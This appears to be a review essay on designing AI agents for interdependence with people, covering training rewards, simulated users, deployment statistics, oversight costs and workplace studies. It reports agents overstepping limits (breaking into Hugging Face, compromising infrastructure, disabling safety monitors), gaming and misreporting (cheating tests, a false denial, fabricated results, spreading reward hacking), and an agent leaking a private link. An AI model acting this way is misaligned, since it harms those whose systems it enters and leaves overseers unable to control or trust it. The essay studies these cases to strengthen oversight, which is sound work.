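In their running example, a student draws correct diagrams of the forces on an object but explains them wrongly. An ordinary assistant prescribes a worksheet. The assistant they want would suggest to the teacher that the student might be confused by the vocabulary, help to test that idea, and remember the result. They sketch an objective with three parts:

objective = task reward − λ₁ × difference in beliefs − λ₂ × difference in goals

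The differences are between the assistant's and the expert's views of the matter in hand, and the λs set how much each one counts.

An assistant could score well on this by flattering the expert or by persuading the expert to adopt the assistant's mistakes. Jain and Khurana recognise this danger and want the assistant to contest a belief when the evidence is against it, but a formula that penalises difference would discourage that. Developers also can't observe an expert's beliefs directly, so they would have to train on indirect signs, such as whether the expert and the assistant predict the same outcome. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment. Its description of training seems broadly right, but its remedy may be more than most work needs. The billing agent, for example, has to learn one fact about the finance report, which it could get by asking one good question.

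Wu and colleagues had already taken a more modest route by rewarding each reply for how the rest of the conversation goes. For a user with goal g, the value of a reply is

value of reply = average of R(whole conversation, g) over simulated continuations

R = success at the task − penalty for length + score for interactivity

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user and continues the conversation for one or more turns after each candidate reply. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit of 1, and roughly reflects how much of the user's attention the conversation takes. Another language model assigns the interactivity score.

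In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model immediately writes one that also removes common words, which the user did not want. A reward for immediate helpfulness favours that reply because it looks complete. Rewarding replies for their results two turns ahead favours first asking what the user wants, since the answer leads to code that works.

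On simulated coding tasks, the share of tests passed rose from 9.3% for the ordinary model to 13.0% after one form of this training, compared with 11.0% when the model was only instructed to ask. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 16.5% with the training and to 12.5% with the instructions. Interactivity improved much more, as expected, since it was part of the reward. The starting scores were so low that the gains are weak evidence about frontier models, which seldom need a user's help with such problems. The method should still be useful wherever the user's wishes are unclear, because coding skill alone doesn't reveal them.

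Wu and colleagues reward the model for conversations that end well, and the model learns which questions lead to that result. Neither this reward nor the one Biswas and colleagues used for their soup-making agents requires a theory of shared understanding. The quality of Wu and colleagues' training is limited by the quality of the simulated user.

### Simulated users and rating scales

Simulated users make mistakes. Annotators for Barres and colleagues read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer, and found errors in 47% of those about airlines and 40% of those about shops. Errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shop conversations, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the customer's own goal. In telephone support, where the simulated phone limited what the customer could do, 16% of conversations contained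 errors and 6% contained errors that made the task impossible. An agent could hardly score 99% if its customers made the task impossible in 6% of conversations, so either the simulated customers have also improved since 2025 or stronger agents can rescue some of those conversations.

Simulated users can resemble real users in some respects. Shao and colleagues found that the kinds of failure that were common with real people were mostly common with simulated ones too (a rank correlation of 0.80). But agents overlooked the limits of their tools and surroundings in 28% of real sessions and only 13% of simulated ones. Simulated users also always reply, while people in the office experiment with the delivery robot answered about a quarter of its questions. An agent that learned to ask questions with simulated users may therefore ask far too often at work.

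Shao and colleagues also measure how evenly the two parties take the initiative. A language model marks each message that directs the work or establishes a shared understanding. If the agent sends a proportion p of those messages and the person sends q, then

initiative entropy = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

The score is 1 when the person and the agent share the initiative equally and 0 when one of them has all of it. A nine-to-one split gives 0.47. With real users, the score was lowest for related-work sections (0.63), where satisfaction was also lowest, because users had strong views about the literature and often had to direct the agent step by step. However, an equal split isn't a sensible target in itself. An engineer who interrupts the billing agent once with the right fact has contributed well, but the score would stay close to 0 if the agent took the initiative the rest of the time.

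Other measures rely on the user's impressions. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* and tested them in three studies with 409 people, who played a cooperative card game, used a language model or worked with a decision-support system. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperative the AI seems during one piece of joint work. Its questions, drawn from the theory of joint activity, concern eight qualities of a good partner, including whether it shows its state and intentions, behaves predictably, accepts direction and knows its own limits. The Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team, which the researchers expect to build up over repeated work. It covers the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the AI's.

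Both scales distinguished partners that cooperated well from those that did not. Both also have a version for human partners, so researchers can compare an agent with a colleague. Designers can use the scales to check whether users notice a change meant to make an agent more predictable or easier to direct.

These ratings do not measure whether the work improved, and they can be high when it has not. The programmers in METR's trial felt faster but were slower, and the researchers with the shared plan felt more in control but did not find the results more useful. A developer who rewarded an agent for high ratings could end up with one that is pleasant to work with but no better at the job. For the billing agent, the engineer's ratings would be most informative alongside a record of how long the engineer spent on the repair and whether the finance report was still correct at the end of the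 month.

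## What is seen when agents are deployed

In a trial, researchers choose the tasks, and the participants know that someone is studying them. People who use agents at work pick their own tasks, change the settings and leave the agent alone for as long as they like. Records of this use show how people and agents behave outside trials, but not which design would have done better.

### From approving to interrupting

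Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Anthropic divided sessions into turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users were coming to trust the agent or giving it larger tasks. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. After mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users had doubled.

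A long turn doesn't always contain much work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses records from companies whose programmers work with Claude Code, describes a run of more than three hours spent mostly waiting for or checking on other software. Jellyfish also found that people were little involved in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones. This is nearly true by definition, because Jellyfish ends a turn when the user steps in.

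In Anthropic's data, users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every agent action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for trouble. Some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals, because a user who approves every command can object by refusing one, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. The figures therefore show that experienced users still steer, but not that they steer more overall. The Decoder concluded more cautiously from the same data that these users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

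The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then, and those who stayed may have given it harder work.

### Why the work stops

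Anthropic had Claude, its language model, sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
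| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent that lacks a password cannot continue without its user, which is hard interdependence. When an agent offers a choice of approaches, it could usually have picked one itself, so this is closer to soft interdependence. In about a third of interruptions, the user told the agent something it had missed or got wrong, as the engineer's remark about the finance report would. The categories don't show how many of those corrections a better agent would not have needed.

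On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic sees this as a reason to train agents to recognise their own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Users who turn approvals off seem to be moving towards a different form of interdependence, with fewer compulsory contacts and more optional ones, rather than towards autonomy. On Feng and colleagues' scale, they are moving from approver to observer. But an observer on that scale has only a log and an off switch, while these users interrupt the agent to explain things and then let it carry on. Most of the evidence comes from short turns, though. People can easily keep an eye on an agent whose turn ends within a minute, but may not do so when a repair runs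 all night.

### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

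This division of labour seems sensible, but some decisions belong on both sides of it. The agent would normally decide which database table to change, because that is part of how to repair the billing software. But this is also the decision for which the agent most needs the engineer's knowledge of the finance report.

Users who knew more about the task got more work out of each instruction. The agent typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Expertise here means knowing the subject rather than programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a reconciliation script must enforce, and notices the case it mishandles at the end of the month.

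Sessions with knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. Novices achieved success that could be verified from the records, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. If these differences reflect expertise, a person's contribution and the agent's independence can grow together, because good direction lets the agent do more before a person has to step in.

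Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which rules out some other explanations. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A smooth session may therefore have made its user look more expert.

OpenAI has published figures on the agents its own researchers use. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, shows that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an account of OpenAI's November figures, reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks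 on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in software that runs models.

The 46% figure is good evidence that agents can finish a lot of substantial work alone. The figure for longer tasks is harder to interpret. OpenAI takes it to mean that agents need significant human steering to succeed, but some of those tasks might have succeeded without it. A count of interventions, like a level of autonomy, also doesn't distinguish rescuing a stuck agent from mentioning a useful fact.

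Human attention is also becoming scarce. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Even if researchers had done nothing but watch agents, they could have spent only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. Fortune (2026) reported that a few people run many agents while most use them sparingly, so the load is uneven.

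### How far to trust a company's figures

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents they measured, choose what to publish, and hold data that outsiders can't inspect. Because Anthropic charges for the use of its models, it has a commercial interest in its claim that people could safely grant them more autonomy and in its advice that governments should not require a person to approve every action.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed some less flattering findings. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 73% of agents' actions through its API, but this is an upper limit because, as the company warned, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. OpenAI stressed how often its agents needed help, which it had no commercial reason to do, although this may reassure people who worry about losing control of AI research.

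Records of when a turn began or whether a user interrupted it are more trustworthy than ratings of success, complexity and expertise, because they leave little room for interpretation. The ratings depend on a language model's reading of a transcript, and Anthropic did not observe whether anyone later used the code. Its June figures also exclude sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are where autonomy matters most.

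The advice about approvals needs separate support. Experienced users may turn approvals off because approvals catch nothing or because they are tedious, and Anthropic didn't measure whether harmful mistakes became more common afterwards. The office experiment, in which people ignored most of a robot's questions, is a better reason to doubt that constant approval is useful. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions can't be undone, and neither source supports removing approval for those.

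### An agent in more than twenty teams

A usage log can record an interruption without showing what it was like for the people involved. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent had its own account, read team chats and documents, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings, and could act without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, including 11 software engineers, and deliberately chose both enthusiasts and critics.

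The agent often misunderstood unwritten rules. It treated every file as current and cited old notes, "overconfidently talking about it like it's the law of the land". It mistook successive versions of a document for contradictions and left comments on them. One morning, many developers had to stop work to deal with these comments. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It also had access to an unfinished poster and inappropriately shared a link to it, though the owner did not want anyone to see it.

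The agent's signals could also mislead people. One participant described asking for help in a chat where the agent responded first. Colleagues saw activity, assumed somebody was handling the problem, and said nothing. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the agent's response looked like positive evidence of understanding, though no one had taken on the task.

People also disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and called it a teammate, while a participant elsewhere said, "My teammates are humans". A colleague was alarmed when the agent privately criticised the tone of a sarcastic joke. Several people felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations to places the agent couldn't read. The coactive design requirements do not directly address this drawback of making people observable to a machine. A team that hides its discussions to protect its privacy also gives the agent less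 of the context it needs.

Anyone could easily tell the agent to stop doing something. But when one participant told it to respond less, it replied "sure", and the participant had no idea where it had stored the instruction or whether it would last. Directing the agent was also difficult because a whole team could give it orders.

Participants wanted the agent to earn its autonomy. Some teams treated it as a new employee and gave it small tasks where mistakes did little harm. Qadri and colleagues recommend this approach, with tight limits at first and more initiative as the agent proves itself. This supports graded autonomy. A lower level of autonomy would have prevented most of the unwanted comments and meetings, but it would also have limited the initiative that led the agent to an obscure bug that one participant thought no human would have found. It would not have shown anyone where the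 agent had stored an instruction, and Qadri and colleagues' other recommendations are more useful for that problem, including clear marks on the agent's actions and an easy way to reverse them.

The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how common they are or whether the teams got more done. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but the researchers who ran the study had no part in designing the agent and kept the raw interviews from the developers. The many unflattering examples suggest that this separation worked. All the participants worked for one company whose staff are used to experimenting with AI, so workers elsewhere might be less patient.

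### What workers want from an AI co-worker

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about 75 qualities, such as honesty and adaptability. Each person rated some of the qualities, either for a human co-worker (732 people) or for an AI (802 people), with the same wording for both.

Respondents wanted 19 of the qualities clearly more from AI and 18 clearly more from people. From AI, they tended to want openness about reasoning, sources and uncertainty, so that they could judge the output and catch errors. They also cared more about AI keeping track of the shared work and confirming that it had understood. They wanted people to own the result and be accountable for it. One interviewee said the worst thing was an AI that made decisions the interviewee should have made and then left them responsible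 for the mess.

This partly fits the interdependence tradition. Workers evidently value observability and grounding, but they don't want a symmetrical relationship. They want the machine to be easy to inspect and a person to answer for what it does.

Respondents in a study by Choudhuri and colleagues disagreed about whether AI should take initiative. Some wanted it to notice needs before anyone asked. Others objected, including one who had to do damage control after an AI acted too early. In the study, a quality is contested if clearly more than a tenth of respondents rated it unimportant or harmful, so most respondents may still have wanted it.

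Only about one in ten invited employees returned the survey, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. Their answers are also preferences, and the controlled trials showed that people can prefer an arrangement that gives them more control even when it doesn't produce better work.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to the opening of their report, which the website beSpacific (2026) republished. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board, and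 that agents had coordinated for days on ways to cheat in the test.

Observability failed because for days people either did not see what the agents were doing together or did not act on it. Predictability also failed, since the testers had set up separate tasks and the agents carried out a joint operation. OpenAI could still stop the agents, but mainly by shutting systems down. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure.

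Having a person approve every action would probably have prevented this, but nobody could have done that for 1,200 agents, and the test would no longer have measured what they could do alone. The agents already had no permission to work together, so lowering their autonomy only on paper would have changed nothing. They needed a limit that held whether or not they respected it. OpenAI's response was largely of this kind, as it paused some training while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

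The incident is also a problem for supporters of interdependence, because the agents' skill at joint activity made them more dangerous. Helping agents coordinate makes them better at whatever they are doing, so designers need to ensure that people as well as agents can see and redirect the work.

In the second case, in October, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary coding work weakened systems that monitor agents for misbehaviour. They apparently treated routine instructions as permission, and one then told the programmer that it had not weakened them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring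 System* (2026).

If the agents were only overzealous, this was a breakdown of common ground, and predictability failed first. The programmers did not expect their instructions to affect monitoring, much as the pilots in the simulator did not expect a new runway to delete their altitude limits. Observability then failed twice in the false denial case, because the person lost a safeguard and received a wrong account of what had happened. More directability would have helped little, since people can't correct a problem they don't know about.

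A lower level of autonomy would probably have prevented both cases if it had applied to the right function. A rule that agents may never change their own monitoring, backed by a technical barrier, would not have depended on how an agent interpreted its instructions. Lowering the level for all the agents' coding work would have been much cruder, because the programmers might have approved the harmful edit along with many harmless ones.

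Both cases show that an agent's own account of its work is not enough for observability. If the billing agent reports that the finance report still works, the engineer needs to see the result of a test that the agent could not have altered. Neither case shows how often such things happen, because OpenAI has not said how many comparable jobs went well.

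## Whether interdependence can guide the development of frontier agents

Developers can act on the case for interdependence only if it gives them something to build. In an invented example, the company with the billing agent wants an agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one while customers keep paying. The agent has to find every program that uses the records, copy the records while new ones arrive, compare the two copies, direct live traffic to the new database, and delete the old one.

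### One migration, specified twice

A manager could quickly specify this agent's autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. The company might place it at level 4, where the user is an approver. The agent would plan and carry out the migration alone, but an engineer would have to approve the switch to the new database and the deletion of the old one.

An interdependence analysis table takes longer, because someone has to judge each step separately:

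| Step | Agent as performer | Engineer as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Find every program that uses the records | Yellow: searches the code well, but may miss the finance department's spreadsheet | Yellow: knows about the spreadsheet |
| Copy the records | Green: fast and reliable | Red: far too slow to help |
| Compare the copies | Green: finds every difference | Green: can point out which differences are harmless |
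| Choose when to switch | Orange: has no access to the date when finance closes its accounts | Orange: has to supply the date |
| Delete the old database | Yellow: may misjudge whether anyone still needs it | Yellow: can ask around |

Only the choice of when to switch involves hard interdependence. Suppose the designers decide to support that relationship and two of the soft ones, and leave the agent to copy and compare by itself. Each relationship then has its own requirements:

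| Step | What the engineer must see | What the engineer must be able to count on | What the engineer must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every program | The programs found and the places searched | The agent posts the list before it copies anything | The list, after which the agent revises its plan |
| Choose when to switch | The proposed time and any remaining differences between the copies | The agent never switches early, and returns to the old database if errors pass a stated limit | The time of the switch, and the switch itself if it goes badly |
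| Delete the old database | The result of restoring the old records from a backup | The agent waits 30 days after the switch | The deletion date, which the finance department can also postpone |

The designers also have to decide what the agent does when nobody answers. Here it can keep both databases running, which costs some money but loses nothing.

From the autonomy level alone, an engineer would know to put an approval button before two steps, but not what to show beside it. With the tables, the engineer would know to build a list that people can add to, a display of the remaining differences, and a way to postpone the deletion.

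The contrast is sharper for the people who train the model. They could use the level to reward finishing migrations with no more than two approvals, but an agent that asked when finance closes its accounts would then score worse than one that guessed. They could instead use the tables to set up practice migrations in which the code contains no trace of the spreadsheet. A simulated engineer would mention the spreadsheet halfway through, and the score would depend on whether the finance report still worked at the end. Questions during the copying step would earn nothing, since nobody can help with that step.

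An auditor would probably prefer the autonomy level, because anyone can check whether the log contains an approval before the deletion, but only someone who knows the company's systems can judge whether a list of programs was thorough. A sensible company would keep the approval rule for its auditors and build the rest of the agent from the interdependence tables. For a small job that anyone can undo, though, the tables would take more time than they saved.

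### When a human check pays

An approval step can also cost more than it saves. Let p be the agent's reliability, meaning the chance that it does the step correctly, and q the share of its failures that a human check would catch. Let L be the loss from a failure and c the cost of the check, both in hours of work. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With one, it is (1 − p) × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost c. The check therefore pays when

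(1 − p) × q × L > c

Suppose an engineer catches 60% of failures, a failure costs 40 hours to put right, and a check takes half an hour. If the agent is right 95% of the time, checking saves 1.2 hours on average and is worth doing. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it saves 0.24 hours and is not. The break-even point is a reliability of about 97.9%. The table shows how the answer changes with the other quantities:

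| Case | p | q | L (hours) | c (hours) | Average saving (hours) | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes |
| More reliable agent | 0.99 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.24 | No |
| More reliable agent, higher stakes | 0.99 | 0.6 | 400 | 0.5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Inattentive engineer | 0.95 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | No |
| More reliable agent, better display | 0.99 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.32 | Yes |

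If agents fail a tenth as often, a failure has to do ten times as much damage for the same check to be worthwhile. Companies should therefore drop many checks as agents improve. But they also tend to give better agents bigger jobs, and if the stakes grow faster than the failure rate falls, checking becomes more valuable. Within one migration, the engineer may soon have no reason to check how the agent compares the copies, but good reason to check before it deletes the only complete set of old records.

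Choosing a level of autonomy determines whether the check happens. Designing for interdependence can change q and c by showing the engineer the one fact that matters and making it quick to understand. In the last row of the table, this makes a check worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise be too reliable to need one.

The rule overstates the value of checking in one respect, because it assumes that the engineer never spoils good work. The pooled experiments on human-AI pairs suggest that people often do when the AI is better at the task than they are. If the engineer wrongly overrules a sound decision 2% of the time and loses 10 hours each time, the average loss is about 0.2 hours per check, which is nearly all the time saved by checking an agent that is right 99% of the time. The rule also understates the value of interdependence, because it counts only failures and leaves out remarks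 that turn an adequate migration into a better one.

### What people can still add

Agents are quickly becoming more reliable at work that would take a person several hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures do not isolate improvement in the agents.

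With the same engineer and the same half-hour check as before, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time is worth checking whenever an unnoticed failure would waste more than about an hour and a half. At the 79% success rate that OpenAI found for monitoring training runs, the threshold rises to about four hours. On these figures, checking is still worthwhile for a great deal of work. But the trend supports those who expect people to become unnecessary, and a design target for frontier agents should suit the agents of two years from now as well as today's.

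People's advantage in judgement may not last either. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

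A common reply is that people know things that agents do not. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, list situational context and tacit knowledge among the things experts bring. The reply is correct but weaker than it looks, because agents lack much of this knowledge only until somebody gives them access to it. If the company let its migration agent read the finance department's calendar, the engineer would no longer have to supply the date, and the orange cell in the table would turn green.

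People sometimes contribute a new decision rather than existing knowledge. Suppose the agent finds that it can either finish the migration this week and delay the finance report by a day, or keep the report on time and run both databases for another month. It may describe the choice perfectly and still find no answer in the company's files, because nobody has had to decide before. The head of finance and the head of engineering may disagree, and the answer depends on what they are willing to give up. A more capable agent will find more of these choices and explain them better, but the people who bear the consequences will still have a reason to make them.

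This supports a smaller role for people than is usual in the robotics tradition. They would make a few decisions per job, and the agent would have to recognise when one was needed. Agents are not yet good at this. In *Toward Collaborative AI*, Rathnayake (2026) reviewed agents in six fields, including software, drug development and finance, and found that in all of them agents could execute tasks competently but often struggled to determine when to act, pause or involve a human. Developers who accept the forecast that agents will soon do most of the work therefore have good reason to train this ability now, since it will matter in whatever work remains shared.

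### Hundreds of agents and one engineer

Even a few decisions per job add up when one person has many agents. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day in October, which left them at most about ten and a half minutes of attention for each hour of agent work. More than two thirds had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. A company with 500 agents that each needed one half-hour check a day would need about 31 people working full time on checks.

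People therefore cannot closely supervise every agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that they cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points. How often these occur should depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also recommends reviewing work in batches and using AI to help with oversight. Finally, it recommends relaxing approvals once an agent has proved reliable, which is a sensible way to grant autonomy in stages.

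Some software teams already work in roughly this way. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Brian Yang of OpenAI, whose team built the advertising product for ChatGPT with Codex agents and no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, confined its agents to sandboxes, and reviewed proposed changes in batches. Yang described engineers as managers of agents and advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually, since his team had encountered sloppy code and unsafe actions. The talk shows that a team can deliver commercial software while people read only part of what the agents do, although it is an account by someone who built the product, not a controlled trial.

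Supporters of interdependence can accept all of this, because they never asked for constant attention. An interdependence analysis table partly serves to find the steps where attention would be wasted, such as the copying in the migration. The table can also help engineers decide what to put in a batch. An engineer responsible for 40 migrations could review all 40 lists of affected programs together, because the same knowledge of the finance department applies to each.

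AI reviewers can help people cover more in the limited time they have, but they make errors of their own. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how investigators studied the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. No small group of people could have read them all, so the investigators used AI agents for the analysis. These AI analysts repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. The Singapore recommendations are still sound, but a company that follows them will have to devote some of its staff's limited attention to checking the AI reviewers.

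### Overseers who lose the ability to oversee

A half-hour check is worth the time only if the person doing it remains good at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents make this unlikely. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies develop and deploy agents contributes to the problem.

Oversight can weaken when the person who wants a migration finished must also judge whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and the user approves one request after another until approval becomes a habit. Meanwhile, the user does less of the underlying work and so loses some of the skill needed to recognise a mistake. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to language-model agents.

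Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge had no reason to consider. Developers often train and evaluate agents with signals from users, including their approval of the work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such plans make users less careful, and their approvals then become an even worse guide for training. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever developers use approval as a substitute for the well-examined decision they wanted.

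The proposed remedies are for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers could build interfaces that ask engineers to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, present a finished unit of work as one set of changes, and require explicit verification before a consequential step. Organisations could rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and ensure that whoever approves an agent's work does not benefit from approving it.

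Mitchell and colleagues' most useful suggestion for the checking rule is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. This lets a company estimate q, the share of errors the overseer catches, instead of guessing it. If an engineer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, q is about 0.6. If the engineer catches only 4, the check is no longer worthwhile, and the company should redesign or abolish it. Measuring people this way is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the results.

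Their other remedies take time, but may be worth it. Suppose extra friction doubles the length of a check to an hour and raises q from 0.2 to 0.6. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, the quick check takes 0.5 hours and saves 0.4 on average, while the slow one takes 1 hour and saves 1.2.

The paper addresses three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues respond that explanations help only people who still have the attention and skill to judge them. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, which they doubt, partly because training on human preferences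 depends on the judgement of the same tired users.

The argument is plausible, but the paper is a review that argues for a position and contains no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and some from studies of people who used AI to write essays. But the licensed operators in the nuclear simulator showed no loss of awareness as automation increased, and Anthropic's experienced users interrupted their agents more often than newer users did. Mitchell and colleagues' strongest point is their objection to approval prompts that nobody has tested. Few developers seem to measure how often the person supervising an agent notices that it has failed to complete its task, though they carefully measure how often it succeeds.

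### When the agent's account is false

Even an alert overseer can be misled. The theory of joint activity assumes partners who intend to work together, and an agent that hides its failures breaks this assumption. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task hid this by presenting unsupported results, substituting one source for another, or fabricating a file. The reasoning an agent writes down may also differ from what led to its actions.

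This is a serious objection to relying on the agent's messages, but a much weaker one to observability itself. In the migration, a small program can count and compare the records without involving the agent, and the backup test can run under an account that the agent has no permission to use. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures, including comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions and occasionally giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether it admits that it cannot.

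Directability needs the same treatment, so the company must be able to withdraw the agent's access to the database from outside. These are ordinary security measures, and a designer could arrive at them without knowing about joint activity. The interdependence analysis helps mainly by identifying which facts are important enough to need independent evidence.

Neither approach solves the problem of agents that conceal their failures. If an agent can predict what its overseer will inspect, it can fail where the overseer does not look. The overseer may then catch 60% of honest mistakes but almost no concealed failures. Testing the overseer with planted errors would not reveal this gap, because planted errors imitate honest mistakes. Setting a level of autonomy offers no better protection, since an engineer who relies on a false summary has not checked the step they approve. As long as developers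 cannot rule out such behaviour, they should limit what the agent can damage and treat human review as a second line of defence.

### When faults spread between agents

Interdependent agents can usually see and use one another's work, which also lets mistakes spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check the code was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was to use a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the test.

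When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record contained one accepted cheat, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. The gpt-5.6-luna agents often cheated even without an example to copy, apparently because their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

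Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. This result alone does not prove that seeing rejected cheats leads agents to cheat, because a similar share, 33%, cheated in the first round of another team experiment, when the record was empty. But when Vaid showed agents the same working cheat under different labels, most of them copied it even when the label was "rejected".

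The largest experiments connected 256 agents in a network where each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

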